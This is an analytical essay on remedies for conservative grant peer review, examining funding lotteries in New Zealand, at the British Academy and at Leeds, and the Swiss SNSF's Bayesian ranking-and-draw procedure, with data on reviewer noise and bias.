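# Funding lotteries, person-based grants and other remedies for conservative peer review

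## How panels lose unconventional proposals, and how a remedy can be judged

Most public funders of research use grant peer review to decide which projects get money. Scientists write proposals, other scientists score them, and the funder pays for the best-scored ones until the budget runs out. The panel is the group of experts who score or discuss the proposals and recommend which to fund. The funding line is the point in their ranking below which proposals get nothing. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of research in the life sciences, set up its version in the late 1940s, and many other agencies copied it.

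Critics of panels tend to complain that they cannot reliably rank proposals close to the funding line, and that they mark down proposals that depart from accepted approaches. Funders have tried several remedies. Some draw lots among the proposals that reviewers approve, and a few draw lots before review. Some fund people instead of projects. Others let a program manager (a named official, with reviewers only as advisers) choose the projects, or let one reviewer overrule the panel. The hard question is whether these remedies save correct novel work, meaning work that departs from accepted approaches and turns out to be right. A panel that turns down sound work makes a false rejection. A funder that loosens its standards to avoid false rejections will probably also make more false acceptances, meaning it will fund more unsound work.

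### From score to money

Much of the evidence comes from the NIH's review procedure, which *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes. Three assigned reviewers read an application in depth and give it preliminary scores. The average of those scores determines whether the full committee discusses the application, and roughly half of applications are not discussed. After the discussion, every eligible member gives a score. The NIH averages these scores and converts the average into a percentile, which is the percentage of applications before that committee that scored as well or better, so a lower percentile is better.

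Staff at the relevant NIH institute, rather than the reviewers, decide which applications to fund. They work down a list ranked by score until their budget is spent, though they have some discretion. In *NIH Peer Review*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso present this separation of scientific judgment from funding decisions as one of the system's strengths. Lindner and Nakamura studied 39,337 new applications for the NIH's standard project grant in 2007 and 2008, of which 17.4% were funded. About 15% of the awards went to applications that would not have been funded on score alone.

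An unconventional proposal can therefore fail early, on the judgment of three people, or later, in the meeting. It is unclear whether the meeting helps. Wang (2026) surveys the earlier studies in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. In one, two randomly composed panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores before it. In another, discussion moved about one application in ten across a hypothetical funding line, more often down than up.

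### Noise and bias

Two different faults can cost a good proposal its money. Suppose reviewer $j$ gives proposal $i$ the score

$$s_{ij} = q_i - b\,u_i + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the proposal's merit, $u_i$ is 1 if the proposal is unconventional and 0 if not, and $e_{ij}$ is an error that averages zero over all the reviewers whom the funder might have asked. The error term is reviewer noise: differences in scores that come from which reviewers happened to get the proposal. The term $b$ is conservative bias, a systematic tendency to score unconventional work below conventional work of equal merit. Averaging over $n$ independent reviewers divides the variance of the noise by $n$. It leaves $b$ exactly where it was.

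The figures on noise that advocates of lotteries quote most often come from Australia. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) obtained the panel scores for 2,705 proposals to the National Health and Medical Research Council in 2009, of which the council funded 620. Each proposal went to one of 45 panels with seven to 13 members. Graves and colleagues simulated slightly different panels by drawing scores at random, with replacement, from those the real members gave, so one member's score might count twice and another's not at all. They checked whether each proposal's rank stayed on the same side of the funding line.

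Only 255 proposals (9%) were above the funding line in every draw, and 1,662 (61%) were never above it. The other 788 were above it in some draws but not others. By subtraction, the council had funded 365 of these and rejected 423, so 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with other reviewers. In the least consistent panel, one proposal ranked anywhere from fifth best to worst.

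A grant counts as "sometimes" unfunded if its range of ranks crosses the funding line at all, so the 59% is not the probability that a second panel would have rejected a funded grant. The simulation probably understates how much two separate panels would disagree, though, as Graves and colleagues expected, because the resampled scores all came from people who had sat through the same discussion, usually led by the same two spokespersons. In a ranking model fitted to Swiss proposals, the order near the funding line was also too uncertain to support a sharp cut-off.

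A perfectly consistent panel could still be wrong. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) examined how well review percentiles predicted the success of 6,873 cardiovascular grants that the NIH's heart institute funded between 1980 and 2011. It counted a grant as successful if it produced a "top-10% article", a paper with more citations than 90% of papers of the same topic, type and year. It measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful grant had a better percentile than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking would score 1.0 and random guessing would score 0.5. The heart institute's percentiles scored 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.53). Grants with better percentiles produced somewhat more top-10% articles, but they also had bigger budgets,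 and percentile was not associated with the number of top-10% articles per million dollars.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, found much the same across the whole NIH. Among 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, the area under the curve was 0.54 for predicting whether a grant's citations would exceed the median. An earlier analysis of over 130,000 grants, including many with percentiles worse than 40, had found that better scores went with higher productivity. Fang and colleagues accept that result but argue that it depends on the full range of scores, whereas NIH funding lines had by then settled around the 10th to 20th percentile, where scores carry very little information.

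Noise affects every proposal near the funding line, conventional or not. The best-known experiment on bias against unconventional proposals is by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They took over the first stage of a real grant competition on endocrine disease at a US medical school, which had 150 short proposals and 142 evaluators. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 evaluator–proposal pairs, with the names of applicants and evaluators hidden. A professional librarian had assigned subject keywords to each proposal, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature.

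With controls for topic, the applicant's record and features of the text, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Most of the drop occurred in the most novel fifth, and at the low end a little more novelty raised scores. Novel proposals' scores were lower but no more scattered than the others, as one would expect from bias rather than noise.

This is decent evidence, but it is weaker on novelty than the random assignment suggests, because only the evaluators could be assigned at random. The estimate rests on the 689 pairs for which the controls were available. Without any controls, it shrinks to −0.25 with a standard error of 0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that the controls reveal a penalty that other differences between proposals had hidden. A sceptic could argue that the size of the penalty depends heavily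 on the statistical model. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that highly novel proposals are worth less on average, in which case some of the penalty reflects good judgment. But their finding is consistent with a systematic review of 105 studies, which, according to Wang, concluded that a bias against innovative work is the clearest documented effect of grant peer review.

Azoulay and colleagues retell the famous case of the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who sent the NIH a proposal with three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked two but unanimously opposed the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the chance that new DNA would find its matching sequence was vanishingly small. The NIH funded the grant but strongly recommended dropping the third project. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway, had good evidence within four years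 that it worked, and shared the 2007 Nobel Prize for the resulting methods. The review of his 1984 renewal opened with "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." This is a very clear example of correct, novel work that review would have stopped, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody keeps a list of the projects that reviewers advised against and that then failed.

### What a draw does to the penalty

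If panels cannot rank the good proposals, funders could use partial randomization, in which experts review proposals and chance settles some of the decisions. Graves and colleagues suggested a version of this in 2011, with panels sorting proposals into certain funding, certain rejection and a middle group that goes to a random draw. Fang and Casadevall (2016) made the fullest early case in *Research Funding*, where they proposed a "modified lottery" for the NIH.

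Their scheme has two stages. Reviewers first decide which applications are good enough to enter the draw, in effect setting a pass mark. A computer then picks winners at random from that pool until the money is gone. If there is money for 10% of applications, the pool might hold the top 20 to 30%. Losers stay eligible for the next draw four months later, and each researcher may enter one application per draw. Reviewers write critiques only for applications that miss the pass mark, so they no longer need to meet face to face to argue over rankings.

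Fang and Casadevall think experts can weed out infeasible or badly conceived proposals and fail only at ranking the rest. They say the existing system already behaves like a lottery, so funders may as well have the benefits of a fair one. They list savings in money and time, but they call fairness the primary advantage. The draw would remove sources of bias, they argue, and might promote new areas of research that have few supporters on panels.

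As a remedy for noise near the line, this seems basically right. As a remedy for bias it works only in part, and a small example shows how large a part. Take 100 proposals of equal merit, 20 of them unconventional, and money for 20. Without any penalty, unconventional proposals would win about four awards, or 20%. Suppose that strict ranking by a conservative panel gives them one award, or 5%. Now the funder switches to a draw, and suppose that 60% of conventional and 30% of unconventional proposals reach the pass mark. The pool then holds 48 conventional proposals and 6 unconventional ones, and the unconventional share of awards is on average

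$$\frac{0.3 \times 20}{0.6 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 20} = \frac{6}{54} \approx 11\%$$

or a little over two awards out of 20.

Holding the draw before review gives the same result in this example. If the funder draws about 37 of the 100 proposals by lot, gives them the same review and funds all that pass, it makes 20 awards on average, 11% of them to unconventional proposals. In either order, the draw keeps reviewers' penalty on unconventional work from affecting the choice among proposals that pass, but the penalty still affects which proposals pass. The unconventional share of awards therefore rises from 5% to 11%, compared with 20% under an unbiased procedure.

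A lottery with a high pass mark gives unconventional proposals little more than strict ranking does. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, pass rates of 60% and 30% imply that the unconventional curve sits about 0.78 standard deviations lower. (Strict ranking would then give unconventional work 1.3 of the 20 awards, close to the number assumed above.) If the gap stays the same and the pass mark is lowered until 95% of conventional proposals clear it, about 81% of unconventional ones clear it too, and their share of awards rises to roughly 18%. With money for only 10 proposals and a pool of the top 25, which is in the range that Fang and Casadevall suggest, their share is about 7%, against 5% under strict ranking.

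Assuming that all proposals have equal merit makes the lenient version look better than it would in a real competition, where a low pass mark would let in some bad proposals.

By the same arithmetic, hiring more reviewers, the most natural alternative, makes the outcome worse for unconventional proposals when reviewers are biased against them. Graves and colleagues found that larger panels decide more consistently, and thought the extra cost probably worthwhile. But if all 100 proposals have equal merit, scores within each group differ only by noise, and an unconventional proposal wins only when noise raises its score enough to offset the penalty. Quadrupling the number of independent reviewers halves the spread in scores. The penalty then amounts to 1.56 standard deviations, and strict ranking gives unconventional work about a quarter of one award instead of 1.3.

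*Funding lotteries for research grant allocation* (Feliciani, Luo and Shankar, 2024) reports simulations that used gender as an example of a bias. In these simulations, lotteries with little randomness, such as those that only break ties, did not differ meaningfully from traditional review in fairness. The philosopher Jamie Shaw, who defends lotteries as a route to fairer funding, concludes that funders would have to change how they run them, either by removing the initial sorting by reviewers or by giving different applications different odds. Feliciani and colleagues know of no funder that has tried either.

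### The missing outcomes of rejected work

To judge whether one of these remedies has saved any correct novel work, a funder would need to know what became of the work that ordinary review turns down, and usually nobody knows. The study *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* is typical of the field in this respect. It had outcomes for only the 227 successful applications out of 2,063. The study examined disagreement among reviewers, but an application with one enthusiast and several doubters tends to be among the 1,836 rejected.

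The gap also distorts the results on accuracy above. Lindner and Nakamura, who both worked at the NIH centre that runs the reviews, argue that outcomes of funded grants alone cannot test whether review works. In their data, 97% of funded applications had percentiles of 30 or better, and cutting off most of a range hides a correlation that exists across the full range. They cite a screening test for trainee pilots whose scores had a correlation of 0.64 with passing the course, but only 0.18 among the 13% of candidates with the best scores. The few poorly scored applications that win funding are also unusual, because NIH staff select them and negotiate changes to them first. The areas under the curve of 0.52 and 0.54 therefore show how poorly scores predict outcomes among funded grants, but are almost no help in estimating how many good proposals were rejected.

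Looking harder for the rejected work helps only so much. Older research that Boudreau and colleagues cite found that applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals and the lines of research behind them. An idea that nobody went on to test has no outcome to find. (Conference papers are an exception, since their authors have already done the work, which is why Wang used rejected conference papers to study single-reviewer overrides.)

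Even where outcomes exist, evaluators measure correctness and novelty through proxies, usually citations, which undervalue novel work in the short run. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined research articles from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the top 1% by citations in the long run, but less likely to be top-cited over a short window. One of their examples is a 2004 paper on a microscope that slices tissue as it takes images, which is now used to map brains. The paper did not reach the top 1% in the biology category until 2012, so an evaluation that counted only the first three or five years of citations would not have singled it out.

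Nor do citations establish that a paper is right. Lindner and Nakamura point to studies with more than 1,000 citations that later turned out not to replicate. The other stand-ins have their own problems:

- New keywords, or new combinations of them, indicate that a researcher did something different. A thoroughly wrong idea can score very well.
- Later grants come from other panels, so a measure based on them brings back the bias that the remedy was meant to avoid.
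- Grantees' opinions come from people whom the scheme has just paid, and they rarely have a way of knowing what would have happened under another one.

None of this makes the evaluations worthless, but it does mean that a claim of success needs some unpacking. Three questions do most of the work, and they apply to every remedy:

- What did the evaluators compare with what? Winners and losers of the same draw are alike except for luck. Winners of a prestigious fellowship and ordinary grantees are not, and neither are two funding schemes that attract different applicants.
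- Which outcome did they measure, and how far is it from "correct and novel"? More unconventional awards would show that a funder's choices have changed. Whether any of that work was right is a further fact, which usually needs years and some independent check such as replication.
- Did anyone observe the rejected work? Without it, an evaluation can find false acceptances but has no way to count false rejections.

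According to Lindner and Nakamura, a proper test would fund projects at random from the entire range of applications. A lottery provides part of this test without a separate experiment, because chance alone decides which of the passing proposals are funded. The funder can compare winners with losers to measure the effect of the money, and if it keeps the reviewers' scores, it can also check whether reviewers would have picked better winners. The lottery provides no such evidence about proposals below the pass mark, which include 14 of the 20 unconventional proposals in the 100-proposal example.

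## Drawing lots among all proposals that pass: New Zealand and the British Academy

The simplest form of partial randomization is to draw lots among all the proposals that meet the pass mark. The main formal criticism of this design is that it ignores any differences among those proposals. In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand, the country's main public funder of health research, became the first major government funder to award grants this way. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, followed in 2022.

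### How the Explorer Grants work

The council uses the draw for one scheme, the Explorer Grants, which offer NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for up to two years of early, high-risk health research. The scheme accounted for about 2% of the council's spending when Liu, Choy and colleagues described its first seven rounds in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020). The council thought a draw was a fair and transparent way to choose between equally qualified applicants. It also doubted that reviewers could sensibly rank proposals with such unpredictable outcomes.

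In those rounds the procedure went like this:

1. Applicants sent in a six-page proposal. The reviewers did not learn who had written it.
2. Three panel members each voted yes or no on whether the proposal was potentially transformative and viable. "Transformative" meant that it could radically change what is known or open up a new field, and was not just the next step in existing work. "Viable" meant that the idea and method could work and that the team could make enough progress within the term.
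3. Proposals with at least two yes votes entered the draw.
4. Staff gave each of these a random number in an Excel spreadsheet and funded them in order, starting from the smallest number, until the money ran out.

Applicants then learned whether the panel had declined their proposal, whether it had passed but not been drawn, or whether it had won funding. They could apply again whatever the outcome.

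| Round | Applications | Stopped by the panel | Lost the draw | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 |

These counts, from Liu and colleagues, suggest that chance matters much less in this scheme than its reputation as "the lottery" implies. The panel stopped 78% of applications. Of the 86 that passed, 56 were funded. In 2016 and 2018 there was enough money for every application that passed, and from 2014 to 2018 only seven lost the draw. Of all unsuccessful applications, 91% failed on reviewers' votes. Whether the Explorer Grants protect unconventional work therefore depends mostly on how the reviewers vote.

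### The current rules and the 2026 round

The council has since added a third test, whether the research is likely to advance the health of Māori, New Zealand's Indigenous people, and changed how votes count. Under the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2025 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2024), a proposal that all three reviewers passed on every test went straight into the draw. If only a majority judged it transformative and likely to advance Māori health, the committee discussed it and the three reviewers voted again. Committee members could also "rescue" other proposals by nominating them for discussion.

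The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* abolished the meeting. Three reviewers now vote online, a majority must agree that the proposal meets all three tests, and applicants get no feedback. This probably helps some unconventional proposals and hurts others. A proposal with two supporters and one sceptic now passes without having to survive a discussion, and in one earlier study that Wang surveyed, discussion moved applications below the funding line more often than above it. But a really unusual idea might be expected to have one supporter and two sceptics, and that supporter no longer has a chance to persuade the others.

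Two other rules limit the draw. The council withdraws out-of-scope applications, including basic research that deals only with biological mechanisms and shows no pathway to better health. The random order is also only a recommendation to the council's governing body, which makes the final decision and takes into account government priorities such as a pathway to commercialization. It is unclear whether the governing body has ever departed from the random order.

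In the 2026 round, the University of Otago won eight grants and Auckland won seven, according to the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas*. Together they won as many grants as the whole country did in the 2025 round, which funded 15 according to the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *NZ researchers awarded $71.4M to tackle pressing health issues*. The winning projects vary a lot in how unconventional they look. One at Otago challenges an assumption behind much of the search for new antibiotics, that antimicrobial peptides (short molecules that many organisms use as natural defences) work because they come from living genomes and not simply because of their chemistry. Another will run focus groups on whether young people in mental health services should help write their own clinical notes.

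The scheme may not last much longer. The government plans to abolish the Health Research Council of New Zealand and move health research funding to a new body, Research Funding New Zealand, by 2028 if parliament passes the legislation, according to eHealthNews.nz's *Changes ahead for health research funding* (2026). The 2026 Explorer round opened on 20 November 2025, but the council's *Ideas funding* page listed no 2027 round in early December 2026.

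### What applicants thought of the draw

The council emailed a short anonymous survey to all 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019, and 126 (39%) completed it. Liu and colleagues report that 63% thought random allocation was acceptable for Explorer Grants, 25% did not, and the rest were unsure. For other types of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% against. Many supporters added the condition that the first stage had to leave only proposals of similar merit. Ten respondents wanted the council to fund outstanding proposals directly and draw lots only among the rest.

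Most of the 2013–2018 applicants knew their results when they answered, and their views varied with those results. Among respondents who had won, 78% (18 of 23) found the draw acceptable, compared with 44% (21 of 48) of those the panel had declined. Only five people who had lost the draw replied, and three of them found it acceptable. Winners were also much more likely to reply, with 61% doing so compared with 24% of those the panel had declined. If all three groups had replied at the same rate, support among the 2013–2018 applicants would have been about 50%.

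The 2019 applicants answered before they knew their results, and 68% of them replied. Subtracting the earlier applicants' answers from the totals shows that 37 of these 50 respondents (74%) found the draw acceptable. This is probably the best figure in the survey, because it has the highest response rate and the results of the draw could not have influenced the answers. However, these applicants had just chosen to enter a lottery, and the funder running it asked the questions.

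There is little sign that the draw changed what people proposed. When asked whether the draw had affected how they approached or wrote their application, 69% of respondents said no and 25% said yes. A yes could mean bolder ideas or just different wording. One applicant who said yes had concentrated on showing that the project met the transformative test, knowing that nobody would rank it.

The draw didn't save applicants much time either. Three quarters of respondents spent as long on the application as they otherwise would have, and the median was 10 days. Liu and colleagues had expected a reduction, because time savings are a standard argument for lotteries. They explain, and this seems right, that applicants still had to convince a panel before they could enter the draw.

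### What the randomized comparison measured

In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) used the draw to run a randomized experiment. They tracked 88 researchers who had passed the panel and compared winners of the draw with losers over an average of 3.8 years. According to HERC, an Oxford health economics centre whose researchers took part, this was the first randomized experiment on how medical research funding affects academic productivity.

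They reported the results as rate ratios, the winners' rate of output divided by the losers'. A ratio of 1 would mean the money made no difference. The ratio was 0.95 for publications, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the statistical model) of 0.67 to 1.39. It was 1.06 for citations, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.43.

These intervals are so wide that winning might have lowered a researcher's publication rate by a third or raised it by 39%. It might also have lowered the citation rate by 21% or raised it by 43%. Philip Clarke, one of the trial's authors, described the results as "inconclusive" and the trial as a proof of concept. The trial does not show that research grants achieve nothing.

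The trial was too small to reliably detect effects of the size estimated in earlier research. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* used applications to the NIH from 1980 to 2000, and estimated that a postdoctoral fellowship raised later publications by about 20% and a standard research grant by about 7%. Both effects are well inside the New Zealand interval, which implies a standard error of about 0.19 on the logarithm of the ratio. With the same variability and proportion of winners, a trial would need about 700 researchers for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% effect, and about 5,200 for a 7% effect. The Explorer Grants put 86 applications through to the draw in seven years, and a round in which everyone who passes wins money has no control group.

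The choice of outcomes is also a problem. After a two-year grant ends, less than two years of follow-up remain, on average, for papers to be published and cited, and highly novel papers tend to be cited late. Paper counts may also miss other benefits. An observational study of UK awards, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found no significant difference in publications or citations between successful and unsuccessful applicants, but successful applicants later had significantly more research income.

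Even a much larger trial of this kind would not tell us whether a draw chooses better projects than a panel, or more novel ones. Let $Y(1)$ be what an applicant would produce with the grant and $Y(0)$ what the same applicant would produce without it. Comparing winners with losers estimates the average benefit of the money among applicants who passed:

$$E[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{passed}\,]$$

Since the draw picks at random from this pool, that is also the average benefit per grant under a lottery. The benefit per grant if a panel had picked its favourites from the same pool would be

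$$E[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{passed, and ranked near the top}\,]$$

The case for a draw over a panel depends on how their results compare, but the trial estimates only the draw's results. Estimating a panel's results would require a ranking of the proposals in the draw, and the council's reviewers don't rank. The closest available substitute is the vote count. If the council has kept the individual votes, it could check whether the grant made more difference for proposals that passed unanimously than for those that passed by two votes to one. With so few applicants, the estimate would be very imprecise, and it would still leave out the 308 applications that the panel kept out of the draw.

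### The British Academy's small grants

The British Academy runs the same design on a much larger scale. Its Small Research Grants pay up to £10,000 for projects in the humanities and social sciences. Fellows of the Academy check each application against a quality threshold. About 60% pass, and the Academy draws lots among them to award the grants. It began this as a three-year trial in 2022 and, in April 2025, extended the trial to 2028 (British Academy, *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025).

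The clearest change is that more people apply. The first two rounds drew 1,702 applications, 32% more than in the year before, according to the British Academy's *'Promising' results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023). By early 2025 a single round attracted over 1,100, up from about 600 before the trial.

Applications might have risen for some unrelated reason, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, used a difference-in-differences design. They subtracted the change in applications to two Academy fellowships from the change in applications to the small grants over the same period. This isolates the effect of the draw if all the schemes would otherwise have followed the same trend. They estimate that the switch brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. Numbers rose in every demographic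 category they analysed, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers.

Awards changed too. In the first year, applicants from "Black, Asian, and Other ethnic backgrounds" made up over 27% of winners, up from 18% before. The figures from 2025 give shares of applications as well as awards, which makes it possible to see where the change came from:

| Group | Applications, before | Applications, after | Awards, before | Awards, after |
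|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

Most of the rise in Asian and Asian British researchers' share of awards seems to come from a change in who applied, though the draw may well be less open to unconscious bias, as the Academy says. Before the trial, these researchers' share of awards was about 0.85 times their share of applications. At that ratio, the increase in their applications alone would have raised their share of awards from 11% to about 16%. The actual figure was 17%, so fairer selection could explain at most about one of the six percentage points, and that one could also be due to rounding or luck.

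The change for institutions was smaller. The share of awards going to independent researchers and to people outside the "golden triangle" of Oxford, Cambridge and London rose from 85% to 87%. The Academy says that applications from outside the triangle did not change, presumably meaning their share. So this shift, if it is more than luck, probably does come from selection rather than from a change in who applied. By January 2025 award holders were spread across 112 institutions, some of which had rarely or never won one of these grants before.

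The Academy reports a 70% rise in applications, which would cut each applicant's chance of winning by about 40% if the number of awards stayed the same. Assessors also have far more applications to check, although reducing their burden was one of the trial's main aims. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps to fund the grants, says that the burden has fallen. That is plausible if deciding whether an application passes a threshold takes much less time than ranking it, but the Academy's announcements include no figures on this.

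None of these results concern the quality or novelty of the research. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a wider pool of applicants could broaden the "diversity of ideas", but they only measured the applicants. The Academy said it extended the trial partly because three years was too short to see research outcomes from grants that can run for two years. With roughly 660 applications entering each draw, the Academy could eventually get much more precise estimates than New Zealand has. It will probably need that precision, because a £10,000 grant is likely to have a smaller effect on a researcher's output than the fellowships and grants in the NIH study.

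### Reactions at the University of Leeds

The University of Leeds cited the Academy's trial when it introduced a draw for its internal grants for improving research culture. Leeds used a more cautious design than the Academy. Of 26 new proposals, reviewers rejected 14 and approved six outright for meeting all six criteria. The other six, which had each missed one criterion, went into a draw for the single remaining award. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) collects reactions from the people involved.

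Twelve applicants answered the questionnaire. Seven said the draw had no influence on their decision to apply, and three said it had put them off somewhat. One of the three was frustrated that a proposal with a lower score could win while their own lost. Another asked which model had done the randomizing, how the university had trained it, and how biased it might be. (It was a short script that shuffled the numbers one to six.)

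These are the views of a dozen people at one university, and anyone the draw actually deterred would not have received the questionnaire. Still, they seem at odds with the large rise in applications at the British Academy. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that a draw discourages people who think a panel would rank their proposal highest and encourages people who think a panel would overlook them.

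Some reviewers at Leeds felt that their decisions carried more weight than usual, and found yes-or-no votes too crude. One was aware that passing more proposals would reduce each one's chances in the draw, but said this changed nothing in the end. It could affect decisions, though, because a reviewer with a favourite in the pool has a reason to keep other proposals out.

### Whether the pass mark is conservative

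One objection to this design is that the pass mark can itself be conservative. In the 100-proposal example above, the draw recovered less than half of what unconventional proposals had lost. Davies and Ingram themselves ask whether a draw merely moves reviewers' biases to the setting of the threshold.

A majority vote can make the bias worse. If each of three reviewers independently votes yes with probability $p$, a proposal gets at least two yes votes with probability

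$$3p^2-2p^3$$

Suppose a typical reviewer votes yes on 60% of conventional proposals and 40% of equally good unconventional ones. If a proposal needs yes votes from two of three reviewers, the pass rates are about 65% and 35%, so the conventional proposals' advantage grows from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.8. If one yes vote were enough, the pass rates would be 94% and 78%, and the advantage would shrink to a factor of 1.2. Real reviewers tend to share opinions, which would make both effects smaller.

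The British Academy's answer to the objection is rather weak. Its vice-president Margot Finn argues that partial randomization removes human bias from the assessment of "the very best applications", which is true only of applications that have already passed. The Academy's lenient threshold is a better defence, because a penalty can do less harm when 60% of applications pass than when 22% do, as in New Zealand. The threshold may still have some effect. A fair draw gives each group, on average, the same share of awards as it has of the applications in the draw. So if Asian and Asian British researchers submit 19% of applications and win 17% of awards, the gap arose either at the threshold or by luck. The Academy has not reported a comparable figure for unconventional projects.

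The Health Research Council of New Zealand takes a more direct approach by changing what reviewers look for. It tells them that transformative research "may be challenging to accept" and is likely to be untested and lack supporting data. It asks them to focus on a proposal's strengths and excludes incremental projects, so a safe proposal that an ordinary panel would have rewarded should fail. Hiding applicants' names also stops reviewers from favouring famous ones, although some respondents to the survey doubted that anonymity was possible in such a small country.

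The approach is sensible, but there is no direct evidence that it works. The panel's 78% rejection rate could mean that reviewers are still conservative, or that most applicants sent in ordinary projects that didn't belong in the scheme. The counts that Liu and colleagues published do not separate failures on the transformative test from failures on viability. At least three of the 15 summaries from Otago and Auckland in 2026 mention the team's own preliminary results, which the council does not require. Those results may have helped persuade reviewers, or the teams may just have included them out of habit.

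A conservative panel could do the most damage through the viability test. Reviewers must still agree that "the approach and methodology are suitable", and they will often find an unfamiliar method unsuitable. Mario Capecchi's gene-altering project would easily have passed a test of transformative potential. But the NIH reviewers doubted that it would work, and in New Zealand those doubts would have counted as votes against its viability and kept it out of the draw.

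## Drawing lots only where scores cannot separate proposals: the Swiss method and its successors

The draws in New Zealand and at the British Academy treat all proposals that pass as equals. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, still has panels rank proposals and draws lots only among those near the funding line whose scores are too close to separate. This is a sensible answer to reviewer noise, but it does much less about conservative bias, because a proposal must score almost well enough to win money before it can enter a draw.

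### From tie-breaker to statistical rule

The SNSF first tried drawing lots in Postdoc.Mobility, a scheme that sends researchers with a recent doctorate abroad for up to two years. Research Professional News dates the trial to 2018–2020. In *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* (Trentacosti, 2021), the SNSF's Marco Bieri explains that panels sometimes found it virtually impossible to tell apart proposals near the funding line, but still had to choose between them. He saw a danger that irrelevant criteria or subconscious bias would then decide the choice.

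To draw lots, staff write each proposal's number on a piece of paper, put it in an opaque capsule, and pull the capsules one by one from a transparent bowl while a camera records. The decision letter tells applicants if lots settled their case, so applicants who lose the draw learn that the SNSF would have funded them if it had had more money.

In 2021 the SNSF made lots an option in all its schemes. In 2022 it introduced a "Unified Evaluation Procedure", in which a statistical model, rather than the panel's own sense of a tie, picks out the proposals for the draw. According to the SNSF's *Evaluation procedure*, most proposals now go through these steps:

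1. At least two external reviewers, and then at least two panel members acting as referees, rate the proposal from 1 to 9.
2. The panel can reject clearly weak proposals without a full discussion, though it should discuss at least half of all proposals. Any member can ask for a discussion.
3. After the discussion each member votes electronically, and nobody sees the votes until everyone has voted.
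4. The model turns the votes into a ranking.
5. A separate committee sets the funding line according to the budget. If the line runs through a group of equally good proposals, the committee can draw lots or fund none of the group.

Two details could hurt unconventional proposals. First, two sceptical referees can end a proposal's chances at the second step unless someone asks for a discussion. Second, SNSF guidance lets the chair ask members to justify a vote three or more points from the nearest referee's recommendation if their reasons aren't evident. This is a reasonable check on careless voting, but it puts some pressure on a member who loves a proposal that both referees disliked.

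### How the model ranks proposals

*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) sets out the model, starting from the premise that average scores are a poor basis for a ranking. Suppose that nine members of a panel give two proposals a 7, and that a tenth, who is strict with everyone, gives the first a 4 and cannot score the second because of a conflict of interest. The averages are 6.7 and 7.0, though the panel has shown no preference between the two.

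The model splits the score $y_{ij}$ that assessor $j$ gives proposal $i$ into parts:

$$y_{ij} \sim N(\bar{y}+\theta_i+\lambda_{ij},\ \sigma^2)$$

$$\theta_i \sim N(0,\tau_\theta^2), \qquad \lambda_{ij} \sim N(\nu_j,\tau_\lambda^2)$$

Here $N(m, v)$ is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of all scores. Funding depends on $\theta_i$, which is how far the proposal's quality lies above or below the average. The assessor's severity, $\lambda_{ij}$, varies around a personal mean $\nu_j$, which is negative for strict assessors and positive for generous ones. The rest is noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

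The model is Bayesian, so the result for each proposal is a range of plausible values of $\theta_i$, some more probable than others. A computer draws thousands of sets of values that fit the scores, and each set implies a complete ranking. A proposal's expected rank is its average position across these rankings. Equivalently, it is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better:

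$$\mathrm{ER}_i = 1+\sum_{k\neq i}\Pr(\theta_k \ge \theta_i)$$

The spread of a proposal's positions gives a credible interval for its rank. The SNSF uses the 50% interval, which covers the middle half of the positions. If there is money for $k$ proposals, the provisional funding line is the expected rank of the $k$-th best. The SNSF funds proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse. The rest go into a draw for the remaining money, unless there is enough for all of them.

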